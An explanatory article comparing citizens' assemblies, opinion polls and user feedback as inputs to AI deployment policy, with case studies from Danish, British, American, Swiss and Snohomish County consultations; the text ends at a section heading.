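# Citizens' assemblies, polls and user feedback in AI deployment policy, and the problem of ranking competing goals

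## What are these three kinds of public input, and which AI decisions could they inform?

AI deployment policy is the set of decisions about whether and when a company or public body releases or uses an AI system, who gets access, and what rules apply. Governments and AI companies consult the public about these decisions in three main ways. They convene citizens' assemblies, in which residents chosen by lot study an issue over several days and write recommendations. They commission opinion polls, in which a sample of the population answers the same questions. They collect user feedback, which includes the ratings, complaints and habits of people who already use a product.

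None of these methods began with AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, keeps a count of citizens' assemblies and similar bodies. Its *Citizen participation and deliberation* lists 716 in 28 member countries between 1979 and 2023, with more than 80,000 members in all. Of the most recent ones, 41% were about the environment.

The table compares the methods on four points. The commissioning body is the government, company or institute that pays for a consultation, sets its question and receives its results.

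| | Citizens' assembly | Opinion poll | User feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Roughly 30 to 200 residents, drawn by lot from volunteers to match the population | Often a thousand people or more, from a random sample or a panel of volunteers | People who already use the product |
| What they know when they answer | What they learn in days of briefing and discussion | Whatever they knew before the question came | Their own experience of the product |
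| What the question is | An open question of policy | Fixed questions, mostly with fixed answers | Often no more than "was this answer good?" |
| Who receives the answer | The commissioning body, usually in a public report | The commissioning body, and often the press | The company or office that runs the product |

### Assemblies and selection by lot

Smaller assemblies are called citizens' juries, panels or councils, depending on the country, according to DemocracyNext's *Assembling an Assembly Guide*. Across the 289 cases Česnulaitytė analysed in *Models of representative deliberative processes*, full assemblies had 90 members and met for 18.8 days on average, while juries and panels had 34 members and met for 4.1 days. Only six of the 289 were full assemblies.

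Sortition, or selection by lot, takes two stages. Organisers first invite a random sample of the population, commonly 10,000 to 30,000 people (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026, *From Clicks to Consensus*), and those who accept form a pool of volunteers. This pool tends to be unrepresentative of the population. University graduates, for example, accept more often than other people (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021, *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens’ assemblies*). A second lottery therefore picks the panel from the pool under quotas. A panel of 40 might need between 19 and 21 women, with further ranges for age, education and anything else that bears on the issue. Ordinary stratified selection divides people into separate groups and draws a set number from each. Quotas are more flexible because one person counts towards several of them at once.

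*Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) offers an easy way to picture the draw. An organizer would draw 100 names from the pool at random, put them all back if any quota isn't met, and repeat until a set meets every quota. This would take far too long in practice, so de Azevedo and Gölz wrote software that reaches the same result faster.

Quotas mean that volunteers no longer have equal chances of being selected. In one lottery that Flanigan and colleagues examined, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%, yet the older software gave some a chance of 0.03% or less. Their replacement software raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. Quotas also correct imbalances only in the traits they cover. Someone who gives up several weekends to talk about AI may care more about it, or fear it more, than someone of the same age and education who ignored the invitation.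 Kyi and colleagues propose assemblies that would give or refuse collective consent to uses of personal data, including training AI models, and they suggest balancing members' attitudes to privacy as well as their demographics.

Once seated, members hear from experts, interest groups and people whom the issue affects, and they can usually ask for more witnesses. They then discuss the matter, with trained facilitators, and vote on recommendations; a minority report often records the views that lost. The OECD distinguishes this kind of deliberation from debate, where people try to win, and from bargaining, where they exchange concessions. Members look for proposals that most of them can at least live with. (A deliberative poll, which surveys a random sample before and after briefing and discussion, lies somewhere between an assembly and a poll.)

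### Polls and the margin of error

Pollsters can reach many more people than an assembly can hold, but they don't brief them on the subject first. The quality of the results depends heavily on how people enter the sample. In a probability sample, everyone in the population has a known chance of being asked, usually because the pollster draws home addresses or telephone numbers at random. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteer, for example by answering an advertisement or joining a website that pays for survey answers.

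Random selection lets the pollster calculate a margin of error, the distance from the poll's figure within which the true figure for the whole population probably lies. For a sample of 1,000 the arithmetic fits on one line:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.031, or about 3 percentage points.

The two halves represent an evenly split public, which gives the widest margin of error, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. If the pollster ran the same survey 100 times, about 95 of the results should fall within 3 points of the true figure.

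Increasing a poll's sample from 1,000 people to 2,000 narrows the margin of error by only about a point, according to AAPOR's *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023), a guide from the American pollsters' association. The margin for a subgroup of 200 is 6.9 points, so if 200 of the 1,000 people polled claim benefits, the poll measures claimants' views much less precisely than everyone's together. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* puts the margin for the gap between two figures at about twice the margin for each. If 48% of a sample name accuracy as the most important quality in a public chatbot and 43% name speed, with a margin of 3 points on each figure, the 5-point lead could be an accident of sampling because its own margin is about 6 points.

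This arithmetic doesn't hold for opt-in samples, because nobody knows what chance each person had of taking part. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) checked three probability samples and three opt-in samples against 28 benchmarks, mostly from government surveys. The probability samples were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. The opt-in samples overstated the share of adults receiving food stamps by 16 points, an error that would matter in a consultation about benefits. The US Administration for Children and Families (ACF, 2024) notes that people without internet access have no chance of joining an opt-in panel. Some respondents may also be bots. Langer's *Opt-in Online Research* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues that found signs of AI bots in 6% to 19.6% of cases on most of the panels they tested, and in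 41% on one.

Probability samples can also be biased, because the pollster knows the chance that an address will be selected but not the chance that the person living there will agree to take part. All three of Pew's probability samples overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 points, which suggests that people interested in public affairs are also more likely to answer surveys. Assemblies almost certainly have the same bias, since they take days of a person's time and a poll takes minutes.

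### User feedback

Users give some feedback deliberately, by clicking a thumbs-up, choosing between two answers on the screen, or complaining. The rest comes from their behaviour, such as returning the next day or cancelling a subscription. A company can gather huge amounts of both kinds at little cost. Users are also responding to a real system they have tried, whereas poll respondents often have to imagine one.

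Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026) argue in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* that on many health questions officials would learn more from patients and others with a direct stake than from a random sample of the population. The same could well be true of a chatbot for benefit claims.

But feedback comes only from users, and mostly from those who stayed. A person who gave up on the chatbot because they couldn't make sense of it leaves no rating, and neither does someone who never went online. Feedback also misses people whom a system affects but who don't use it. Kyi and colleagues raise this problem with online consent, noting that data on social networks concerns several people at once, so one person's click can expose others who had no say. Similarly, a rating records only that one person liked one answer. It doesn't address policy questions such as who should have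 access or what data the system may keep.

### The decisions at stake

A company that builds AI models decides whether to release each one. It decides who may have access to the model, from what age and at what price, and whether outsiders may download it. It sets the model's default behaviour, which is what the model does when a user has given no special instructions. Some companies publish a model specification, a set of written rules for that behaviour. Later, the company may withdraw a model that people have come to rely on. It also decides how fast to develop more capable systems.

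Public bodies such as counties, hospitals and ministries decide whether to buy an AI system, and then whether to use it on citizens, for instance to answer their questions, sort their applications or select some of them for investigation. Legislatures and regulators make the laws that everyone else must follow when deploying AI.

The methods do not suit all of these decisions equally, largely because of timing. User feedback begins only once somebody is using the system, so it can inform default behaviour or a withdrawal but is little help in deciding whether to release. It is also weaker for public bodies, because a benefit claimant cannot take a claim to another county the way a dissatisfied customer can leave a company. A poll takes days, but respondents cannot judge an unreleased model they have never seen. An assembly could study such a model, but the full assemblies in Česnulaitytė's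 data took an average of 47 weeks from first meeting to last, and the juries and panels took five. A company with several releases a year would probably do better to ask an assembly about standing rules for release than about each model.

Default behaviour is the easiest of the company decisions to open to the public. In 2023 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offered ten $100,000 grants for experiments in public input on model behaviour, but not on release or pace. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) explains that this focus was practical because researchers could compare versions of a model with and without the public's changes. The suggested questions included when an AI assistant should give medical, financial or legal advice, and when, if ever, it should offer emotional support.

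### Advisory and binding input

Input is advisory when the body that receives it may follow it or not, and binding when that body has to carry it out. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, put several steps between a company deciding alone and the public deciding, with rules on persuasion by AI as their example:

- Level 0: the company writes the rules by itself.
- Level 1: it asks for recommendations and interprets them as it sees fit.
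- Level 2: the public process produces finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them under a procedure fixed beforehand.
- Level 3: the company has no veto, provided the rules are feasible and within the remit.
- Level 4: a set condition, such as plans to deploy a new model, starts a binding process automatically.
- Level 5: democratic bodies also control when and how such processes run.

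One company can be at different levels for different decisions. In one hypothetical case, a company's release decisions are at level 2 and its model specification is at level 4. OpenAI's 2023 experiments were at level 1 at most, because the company described them as "not (at least for now) intended to be binding".

Lawmakers can be required to consider public input even when it is only advisory. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking region of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council sets topics for panels chosen by lot. The parliament may reject a panel's recommendations but must debate them twice within a year, according to Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* (2026). In 2022, one panel proposed a partial ban on smartphones in schools. A later group argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025.

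It can be hard to assess whether a government has kept a promise to follow an assembly's recommendations. The Living Library reports that the president of the Polish city of Gdańsk said the recommendations of its 2016 and 2017 assemblies would be binding. *Understanding the policy impact of Citizens’ Assemblies* found that the city had implemented about 75% of them. However, at least 11% came about for other reasons, such as national law or pressure from interest groups, and almost a quarter were too vague or too hard to check.

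Making public input more binding is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues warn that if a company binds itself to a poor process, it will be bound by poor decisions. Hutton Ferris and Kniess recall a public consultation in Oregon in the late 1980s on what should be covered by Medicaid, the state's health care programme for people on low incomes. The participants ranked vasectomies above hip replacements.

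### Five wishes and one chatbot

Unlike the Oregon consultation, most public input does not produce an order of priority. Suppose a county has to decide whether a chatbot should answer questions about benefit claims, such as whether a household qualifies for help with the rent. Residents want speed, accuracy, privacy, a low cost to the taxpayer and a human to talk to. Most of them would probably agree to all five if asked about each separately.

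No design can fully satisfy all five wishes. A chatbot that answers by itself at any hour is fast and cheap, but its mistakes go straight to claimants, and because of them some people will never apply for money they were due. The county could have a caseworker check every answer first. If 1,000 questions arrive each week and each check takes ten minutes, checking would take about 167 hours a week, or four to five full-time staff, and a claimant who writes on Friday evening would wait until Monday. The chatbot would make fewer mistakes if it could read the claimant's file, including details of earnings, rent and illness, but more personal data would then pass through the system and perhaps through the company that supplies it. The county could instead limit the chatbot to general questions and send every personal one to a telephone line. That would protect privacy and let claimants talk to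 a human, but it would bring back the queue that led officials to consider a chatbot. A bigger budget would ease several of these conflicts, but only by giving up low cost.

A poll can show large majorities for all five wishes without contradiction, because respondents never have to give anything up. People who try a pilot version will rate what they can see, so a claimant who gets a wrong answer quickly and politely may well give it full marks. An assembly is the most likely of the three to confront the conflict between these goals, and the OECD's *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions* recommends deliberation for problems that involve trade-offs. Yet assembly members can still ask for a chatbot that is fast, accurate, private, cheap and backed by human staff, and the search for common ground may encourage this. Kyi and colleagues cite a study by Lage and colleagues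 in which three-quarters of the policies that such bodies proposed had the agreement of over 90% of members. Agreement that high could come from groups that worked through hard choices or from groups that avoided them.

The county could instead ask each resident to rank the five goals. Individual rankings do not always combine into one ranking for the whole county, a problem known from voting paradoxes. Even a clear ranking would not settle the design. If residents put accuracy before speed, officials still would not know whether they would wait one day or ten days for a checked answer.

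## What happened when publics were consulted on earlier technologies?

Long before AI, panels of ordinary people gave their views on gene technology, irradiated food and brain implants. Researchers have since studied several of these panels, and for some it is possible to see what lawmakers did next.

### Consensus conferences in Denmark

In the mid-1980s the Danish government created a Board of Technology to study how new technologies would affect society. To involve citizens, the board developed the consensus conference, in which a small lay panel questions experts and then writes a report. Participedia, an online database of public participation, records more than 20 of these conferences between 1987 and 2011, when the government dissolved the board. *Lay Citizen Deliberations* (Hendriks, 2005) traces the format to the United States, where conferences of experts had assessed medical technologies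 from 1977. The Danes put lay citizens at the centre. They wanted to help policymakers understand the society that a technology would enter, and to start an informed public debate.

A consensus conference panel has 14 to 16 members (Fixdal, 1997). A 1992 panel on genetic engineering in animal breeding attended two briefings, then spent several days hearing and cross-examining experts. According to the encyclopedia article *Consensus Conferences*, the questioning ends with an open session of all the experts and panellists, where panellists can return to earlier answers they found unclear or unconvincing. The panel then withdraws with a facilitator to agree on recommendations, often working into the early hours. The experts check the text for technical errors but may not comment on the recommendations, and the panel's report goes to parliament and the press.

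The 1992 panel found it "entirely unacceptable" to engineer new kinds of pet, but ethical to use the same methods to develop a treatment for human cancer. This was a judgement about competing goals, but it covered only two easy cases. The panel left parliament to decide the cases in between, such as a pig that grows faster on less feed.

The Danish parliament acted after some of the conferences. After the one on gene technology in 1987, it decided not to fund work on animals in a research programme. After one on food irradiation in 1989, it adopted a policy against irradiating any food except dry spices. Both panels reported before parliament had settled the matter, but this doesn't prove that they caused the decisions, since members may already have been leaning that way. The board's staff pointed out how often rival groups cited the reports in parliamentary debates, which is better evidence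 that the reports were used than that they influenced decisions. Joss (1998), in *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, surveyed and interviewed members of parliament and concluded that the conferences should help elected bodies assess technology rather than do it for them. Joss also thought such participation was more likely to work in countries with a strong and articulate civil society, so the Danish record may not carry over to other countries.

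### Britain's debate on genetically modified crops

The British government held a national debate on genetically modified (GM) crops after years of conflict over them. Campaigners had attacked trial fields, and the "mad cow" crisis of the 1990s had damaged trust in official assurances about food. An advisory commission with members from several sides of the dispute recommended a broad public debate before any decision on commercial growing. The government agreed and set up separate reviews of the science and the economics to run alongside the debate.

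The debate, called GM Nation?, lasted six weeks in June and July 2003. In *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives*, Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues (2005) describe its design and the problems they met as its unpaid official evaluators. Anyone could attend the open meetings. Six large ones drew about 1,000 people, and local authorities and voluntary groups held more than 600 others, with an estimated total attendance of 20,000. Anyone could also fill in a feedback form, on paper or online, with 13 statements to agree or disagree with and two open questions. More than 36,500 people returned it.

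The organisers knew that people with strong views might dominate, so they also recruited 77 members of the public to ten closed discussion groups. They called these groups "narrow but deep" because few people took part but they had more time. Each group met twice, two weeks apart. In between, the members looked into GM for themselves and kept diaries of what they found.

GMWatch, a group that campaigns against GM crops, reprinted part of the organisers' report, including the official results from the forms, in *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003). Of those who returned a form, 54% never wanted to see GM crops grown in the UK, 2% would accept them in any circumstances, and 8% were happy to eat GM food.

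The evaluators commissioned a survey to find out whether the rest of the country agreed. According to Ipsos' *GM Food*, interviewers visited 1,363 people at home between July and September 2003, just after the debate ended. They found 36% opposed to GM food, 13% in favour and 39% neither. The survey also repeated the attitude statements from the feedback form, which allows a closer comparison:

| View | Agreed on the feedback forms | Agreed in the survey |
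|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers (through cheaper food, on the form) | 14% | 45% |
| GM crops could benefit the environment (through less use of chemicals, on the form) | 14% | 44% |

The two groups were almost equally worried about health, but most people who returned a form rejected the benefits, which around half of the public thought possible. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005) concluded in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making* that the forms did not fully represent public opinion, which combined outright opposition with a good deal of ambivalence. The forms represented the country less accurately than the interviews did, despite outnumbering them by about 27 to one. Pidgeon was also one of the evaluators,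 so the survey and the evaluation are not independent. The survey used quotas instead of a true random sample, so the usual margin of error does not strictly apply, but gaps of 30 to 43 points are far too large for the sampling method to explain.

People who cared enough to take part were more hostile than people who didn't, which was enough to produce this result without any cheating. When the organisers read a sample of 200 answers to one of the open questions, they found only three that used identical text. *UK public strongly rejects GM foods* (Coghlan, 2003) reported that opponents also dominated the meetings, where observers counted five of them for every supporter or neutral person. Some groups opposed to GM crops had urged their members to attend.

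The organisers went further, concluding from the narrow-but-deep groups that the more people engaged with GM, the harder their attitudes became. Members did grow more worried about the risks over the two weeks. But according to the Open University's *Achieving public dialogue*, they also became more willing to accept that GM might bring medical benefits and help developing countries, and they wanted to delay the crops, not ban them. The groups had only 77 members, too few to support a claim about the whole country, and Coghlan notes that many of them relied on second-hand accounts of research, often from interested parties. The polling figures that Ipsos collected do not show attitudes hardening either. Opposition to GM food fell from 56% in February 2003 to 46% in June and 36% after the debate, while the share who neither supported nor opposed it rose from 25% to 39%. Most of those polled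 had probably taken no part in the debate, so the figures cannot show how engagement affects attitudes, but they do make it hard to believe that the country as a whole was turning against GM.

Both the forms and the groups produced conditions rather than a ranking of competing goals. The narrow-but-deep groups wanted more trials, firm regulation, benefits to society as well as to producers, and trustworthy answers about health and the environment. Among those who returned forms, 18% would accept GM crops only if there was no risk of GM material spreading to other crops. But 95% of all respondents thought this risk existed, so for many of the 18%, the condition must have amounted to a refusal. The form had no question about how small a risk they would accept in return for, say, lower pesticide use.

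Many participants suspected that the government had already made up its mind. Michael Meacher, the environment minister until 2003, later said in the Open University programme *GM* that the government "didn't actually want too many people getting into this debate". Malcolm Grant, who chaired the debate, recalled in the same programme that he had fought for a larger budget and more time but still ran it "on empty". Grant did get ministers to promise a public response, and they gave one. But Rowe and colleagues found that the debate had only a minor influence and made no clear contribution to the policy that followed. This is consistent with ministers having decided beforehand, but doesn't prove it.

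A House of Commons committee blamed the government for giving the debate too little money and an "absurdly tight deadline", in a report quoted in GMWatch's *Government face GM debate criticism*. The science review, the economic review and the results of the field trials came out late in the debate or after it, so people discussed GM crops without the evidence meant to inform them. Keeping these strands separate also caused a problem, because the government had commissioned advice on science, economics and public values without saying how it would weigh them against each other. Pidgeon (2004), in *Perceptions and Public Policy*, asked how officials should choose when the three point in different directions, since each has its own standard for a good decision.

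Despite all this, most respondents to the same survey thought debates of this kind would be useful for other new technologies, with 34% saying very useful and 43% fairly useful.

### An American forum on human enhancement

One response to Britain's experience was to consult people much earlier, before companies had invested heavily or campaigners had taken sides. This became known in Britain as "upstream" engagement. Nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, was an obvious candidate. Pidgeon reported that only 19% of people in a British survey in January 2004 could offer any definition of it.

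In the United States, university researchers tried early consultation in March 2008 with the National Citizens' Technology Forum. Its subject was the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities, for example with implants that improve memory. Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, who organised the forum, describe it in *National Citizens' Technology Forum* (2008). Seventy-four people at six sites read a 61-page briefing and met for a weekend. They then joined nine two-hour online sessions, some with experts, and met for a second weekend to write one report per site. Each participant received $500.

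The sites recruited panellists through newspaper and internet advertisements and tried to make the panels match their communities. The panels came close to the national figures for sex and race but not for politics or education. Republicans made up 9% of panellists, compared with 27% nationally, and 31% of panellists had been to graduate school, compared with 9% nationally.

The groups at all six sites doubted that existing regulation could control these technologies. Some wanted a new agency and others a stronger Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medicines. Five asked for fair access, careful safety monitoring, and public and private investment to get the most benefit from the technologies. Four asked for privacy protection. Five also wanted research money to go to treating disease before enhancing healthy people. This is the only main recommendation that clearly ranks one goal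 above another.

Panellists filled in questionnaires before and after the forum, and their answers showed a conflict that the recommendations did not resolve. The share who thought government should guarantee access to enhancements that most people could not afford rose from 57% to 63%. The share who thought individuals, not insurers, should pay for enhancements also rose, from 14% to 32%. Both views can hold if the state helps only those who cannot pay, but somebody would have to decide who qualifies and how much public money to spend. Average support for government spending on enhancement research fell from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale.

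When people are consulted early, the briefing also strongly influences their opinions. Before the forum, 55% of the panellists had no opinion on whether the risks of these technologies outweighed the benefits, and afterwards only 3% had none. Most of them therefore formed their opinions during the exercise, partly from fictional scenes in the briefing, such as a brain chip that delivers information while its owner rests. Experts had checked that the scenes were technically plausible, and two outside reviewers had checked drafts of the briefing for balance. Even so, people who know a technology only through a story are judging the story as much as the technology.

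No public body had decided what to do about human enhancement, and none was waiting for the forum's conclusions. A critical chapter, *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, points out that recruiters had told people the forum would produce recommendations for policymakers, although it had no formal link to any policymaker's decision. The panellists seem to have noticed this, as they left more confident in their ability to discuss such issues but less convinced that their opinions could affect political outcomes.

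### A British jury on editing embryos

In September 2022 a citizens' jury in Britain spent four days deciding whether a UK government should, in any circumstances, consider changing the law to let scientists edit the DNA of human embryos to deal with serious genetic conditions. British law forbids such editing if the embryo will lead to a pregnancy (Wellcome Connecting Science, *UK Citizens' Jury on Genome Editing*).

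Genetic Alliance UK, a charity for people with genetic conditions, recruited the jurors, all of whom had personal experience of inherited disease. This gave a voice to those with the most to gain or lose, but it cannot show what people without that experience think, including those who object to editing embryos on principle. Disabled people who do not regard their condition as something to prevent may also have been less likely to volunteer.

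The jury voted to ask the government to consider a change. It also made 15 recommendations, which Reid-Kelly's *Should we allow genome editing of human embryos?* summarises under transparency, inclusivity and equal access to treatment. As in the earlier cases, the jury listed things to secure but did not rank them. The bar for a yes vote was low, because a juror who could imagine one acceptable use, for one terrible disease, had reason to vote yes, and the government would only have to consider the matter.

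Wellcome Connecting Science, a research and education organisation with no power over the law, commissioned the jury. The resulting report could be useful when parliament next debates embryo research, but no minister had promised to respond to it. The universities of Canberra and Leuven supplied independent evaluators. Wellcome Connecting Science's *Evaluation Report UK Citizens Jury on Human Embryo Editing* (2023) gives the jury's purpose as helping to shape public conversation and decisions about genome editing around the world, particularly in the UK. That aim is so broad that it is hard to tell what would count as failure. Rowe and colleagues had the same problem with GM Nation?, whose organisers set objectives such as running an "innovative" debate. They compared judging success without agreed criteria to a football match in which the goalposts become visible only at the final whistle.

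### Conditions, regulators and timing

In all three countries, and on very different technologies, people tended to answer "yes, if" or "not yet". The wording of the questions explains part of this. The open question on the GM feedback form was about the circumstances in which the crops would be acceptable, and the embryo jury's question was also about circumstances. Groups that have to write a joint report also have a reason to prefer conditions, since a member who is uneasy about a proposal can often accept it once the report includes a safeguard.

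The demand for independent oversight is harder to dismiss, because people who took no part in any discussion also wanted it. In the 2003 Ipsos survey, 79% wanted organisations separate from government to regulate GM food and 80% wanted organisations separate from industry. Only 19% felt confident that the government regulated it adequately. In a smaller survey a year earlier, 59% wanted regulators separate from government. The American panels also put regulation at the top of their concerns, even though no GM controversy had preceded them.

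Participants also kept widening the question. The British government needed to know whether to allow certain crops, but people at the meetings wanted to talk about the power of multinational companies, the handling of mad cow disease, organic farming and fair trade for poor countries. The organisers had anticipated some of this by holding nine workshops in late 2002 to learn how people saw the issue. The complaints about corporate power were relevant to the people making them, who doubted that a company would deliver the benefits it promised or that a ministry would stop it if something went wrong. But a decision about crop licences had no obvious place for these complaints, and an official could easily have dismissed them as irrelevant.

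The Danish conferences on irradiation and animal research seem to have had the best timing, since parliament still had a real decision to make. The GM debate came after years of protest and close to the government's deadline. The American forum came so early that its members had to judge inventions that did not exist.

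## How do citizens' assemblies on AI work, and what have they recommended?

Most people who join an assembly on AI have already used the technology, an advantage that the Americans who deliberated about memory implants in 2008 did not have. Before an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025, 87% of the people surveyed had tried at least one AI tool. The organisers also published figures on who dropped out during recruitment, so readers can see how far the final group differed from the people first approached.

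### From 7,000 letters to 40 members

The AI Center at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, ran the assembly with the University of Geneva. According to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, balanced by age and sex. Each person received a letter asking them to answer a survey about AI and say whether they would like to join the assembly. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 were willing and available for all four days, and the organisers drew 40 members from this group.

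The organisers used a weighted lottery, which gives people from overrepresented groups a lower chance of selection. About 87 of the 177 volunteers had a university education, compared with 15 of the 40 members. If education were the only factor, each graduate would have had about a 17% chance of selection and everyone else about 28%. The real weights also had to balance age, sex and politics. When someone declined, the organisers drew a replacement in the same way.

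| | Answered the survey (734) | Willing and available (177) | Assembly (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Politically left (0–3 on a scale of 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Politically right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The largest gap is geographical, because EPFL is in Vaud and people who lived there had the shortest journey. The gap in education between respondents and volunteers is small enough to be due to chance. Eleven volunteers placed themselves on the political right, compared with about 18 if the group had matched the survey.

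The draw more than closed the education gap, leaving graduates with a smaller share of the assembly than of the survey. This may have brought the assembly closer to the population, because graduates are often keener to answer surveys too. The draw closed only part of the political gap, but in a group this small the remaining difference was about one person, since three members placed themselves on the right and four would have matched the survey.

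Many more people were lost earlier, when nine in ten of those who received a letter did not reply. EPFL AI Center suggests that the deadline was short and that the subject may have put off people who felt they knew little about it. If so, the 734 who replied were already more comfortable with AI than those who did not, and a lottery among them could not correct this imbalance. The organisers did not balance the group by attitudes to AI. They also note that members voted regularly in referendums and that very few were unemployed. The low number of unemployed members is relevant to the group's proposals on job losses.

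### Four days at EPFL

On the first day, the members heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, and talked with two members of the national parliament. On the second day, they heard from more experts and then held workshops, where they wrote down the issues that mattered most to them. After a preference vote, they had eight clusters of issues.

On the third day, the members had to reduce eight issues to five. Each group argued for the five it considered most important and could also propose merging closely related issues. The members merged some and dropped one as a separate theme, though its content could still come up under other headings. Because they reached five mostly by merging, they gave up very little. Five working groups then set objectives, and on the last day the members drafted proposals, edited them together on a large screen and voted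 where they needed to choose between them.

The proposals include:

- on the role of the state, a federal office for AI and lasting funds for research;
- on access and education, training for the whole population, and more money for sport, theatre and clubs so that people keep meeting in person;
- on work, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and help for people who have to change careers;
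- on the origin of texts and images, an official label for human work and a right for authors to refuse its use by AI;
- on responsible practice, new legislation, an independent audit body and a task force against cybercrime.

The EPFL AI Center counts 20 proposals, although the English version lists 19. The members neither ranked them nor estimated their costs. Many would need public money, and the levy on providers is the only obvious new source. A parliament willing to fund only half of the proposals would have to decide for itself which ones the members would have chosen.

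The request for research funding names EPFL as one possible recipient. EPFL also organised and hosted the assembly and supplied its main speaker. In an exit survey, members rated EPFL's neutrality 9.8 out of 11 on average, so they evidently did not feel pressured. They could still have been influenced without noticing, and a host with no stake in research funding would have avoided this doubt.

EPFL published the results in February 2026 as a "working basis" for academic and political reflection. It has no power to create a federal office or a tax, and it planned next to publicise the proposals and look for ways to bring them into future debates.

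### What the Swiss chose when they had only two choices

In the survey before the assembly, the gap between worries about privacy and jobs depended on how the question was asked. When respondents rated their worries one at a time, 65% were very or extremely concerned about the loss of privacy and 59% about job losses. When they could choose at most two priorities for Swiss AI policy, privacy and data protection received 36.4% of all the choices, about four times the 9.1% for preventing unemployment and supporting workers.

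Ethical guidelines and transparency received 21.8% of the choices, and preventing uncontrolled or dangerous AI received 21.3%. The economy (6.2%) and fair access to AI (5.2%) came last.

The assembly's agenda looked quite different from the survey results. Work and access each became one of its five issues, while data protection shared an issue with ethical practice, reliable tools and cybercrime. All 40 members had answered the survey, and four days of discussion may have changed their minds. But the format could explain the difference even if nobody changed their mind, because the survey question allowed only two choices, while the assembly could merge several concerns into one issue. The survey question also shows only that privacy came first, not how much convenience or money people would give up for it.

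### Snohomish County and the 80% rule

In spring 2026, Snohomish County, which has more than 870,000 residents and lies north of Seattle, held an assembly on how the county itself should use AI. The organisers knew of no other American local government that had held an assembly on AI before. Civic Genius, a programme of the non-profit National Civic League, ran the Snohomish assembly with money from five foundations.

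According to Barrett and Greene's *A New Way to Hear from the Public*, Civic Genius recruited for the Snohomish County assembly by sending 15,000 letters and delivering about 250 more by hand through social services and care providers. It selected 40 people, but only 32 came on the first day, and 29 helped to write the final recommendations. This is why National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* gives 40 members, while *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy*, by the local public radio station KNKX, gives 29. Members were each offered $500 for about 40 hours, and there was childcare.

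The county's assembly lost more than a quarter of its members after the lottery had selected a balanced group. If those who left had less free time or interest in AI than those who stayed, the group that voted was less representative than the one the lottery picked.

Over three weekends in May and June, the members heard from academics, company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. They also saw a list of AI tools that the county already used, including one that suggests questions to emergency call takers. Some were surprised that the county used so many. No county employees spoke, because the county executive wanted to protect the assembly's independence. Several members objected that they were writing rules for people they couldn't question.

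A recommendation needed 80% of the votes to pass. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) reports that 35 of more than 50 passed. The assembly's report also included those with between 50% and 80% of the votes, labelled "broad support". KNKX puts the number of "broad support" recommendations at several dozen, which is hard to reconcile with 35 having passed out of just over 50.

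The best-documented proposal to fail was that the county should use AI as a tool for its employees and not to replace an entire department or class of job. It received 79%. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, and one more would have carried it. Jessica Rhodes, a school behavioural specialist who had joined because she was "very against AI", told KNKX that the county couldn't reasonably keep every employee while also paying for a system that did their work. Here the members did face a conflict between two goals, which the proposal would have settled.

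The one unanimous recommendation would let the county use AI only where it is the best solution once matters such as accuracy and accountability are weighed. Someone who wants AI in every office and someone who wants none could both vote for that, because it leaves open when AI is best. Members found it harder to agree on numbers. One group proposed that the county stop using any system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted a limit closer to 5%. The audit recommendation that Barrett and Greene quote requires the county to evaluate accuracy but sets no limit.

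### What the county council did next

The council had voted 3–1 in July 2025 to use an assembly. According to The Herald's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026), the council was expected to hold public hearings and then state which proposals it would carry out, which it would not, and why. The recommendations were therefore advisory. An outside body was to evaluate the process.

Richmond reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI* (2026) that members presented their report on 8 July 2026 and the council formally recognised their work. Jared Mead, one of the two councilmembers behind the project, had told Sanford that the council probably couldn't adopt everything but that filing the proposals away would be "a disappointment". *Assembling in the Age of AI*, New America's announcement of a November online event with both councilmembers, gives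 the number of proposals the assembly approved but doesn't mention any that the county has adopted.

The council did act on a related subject in June, when it paused data centre development for at least six months while it worked on permanent rules (Richmond's *Snohomish County Council approves emergency data center moratorium*, 2026). Rhodes and a few other members had wanted to discuss the environmental effects of data centres, but the facilitators kept bringing the discussion back to the county's own use of AI. These members wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the facilitators agreed to add them as an appendix. The appendix probably didn't lead to the pause, which the council imposed about two weeks before the members presented their report.

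### A health jury in Ireland and a panel in Belgium

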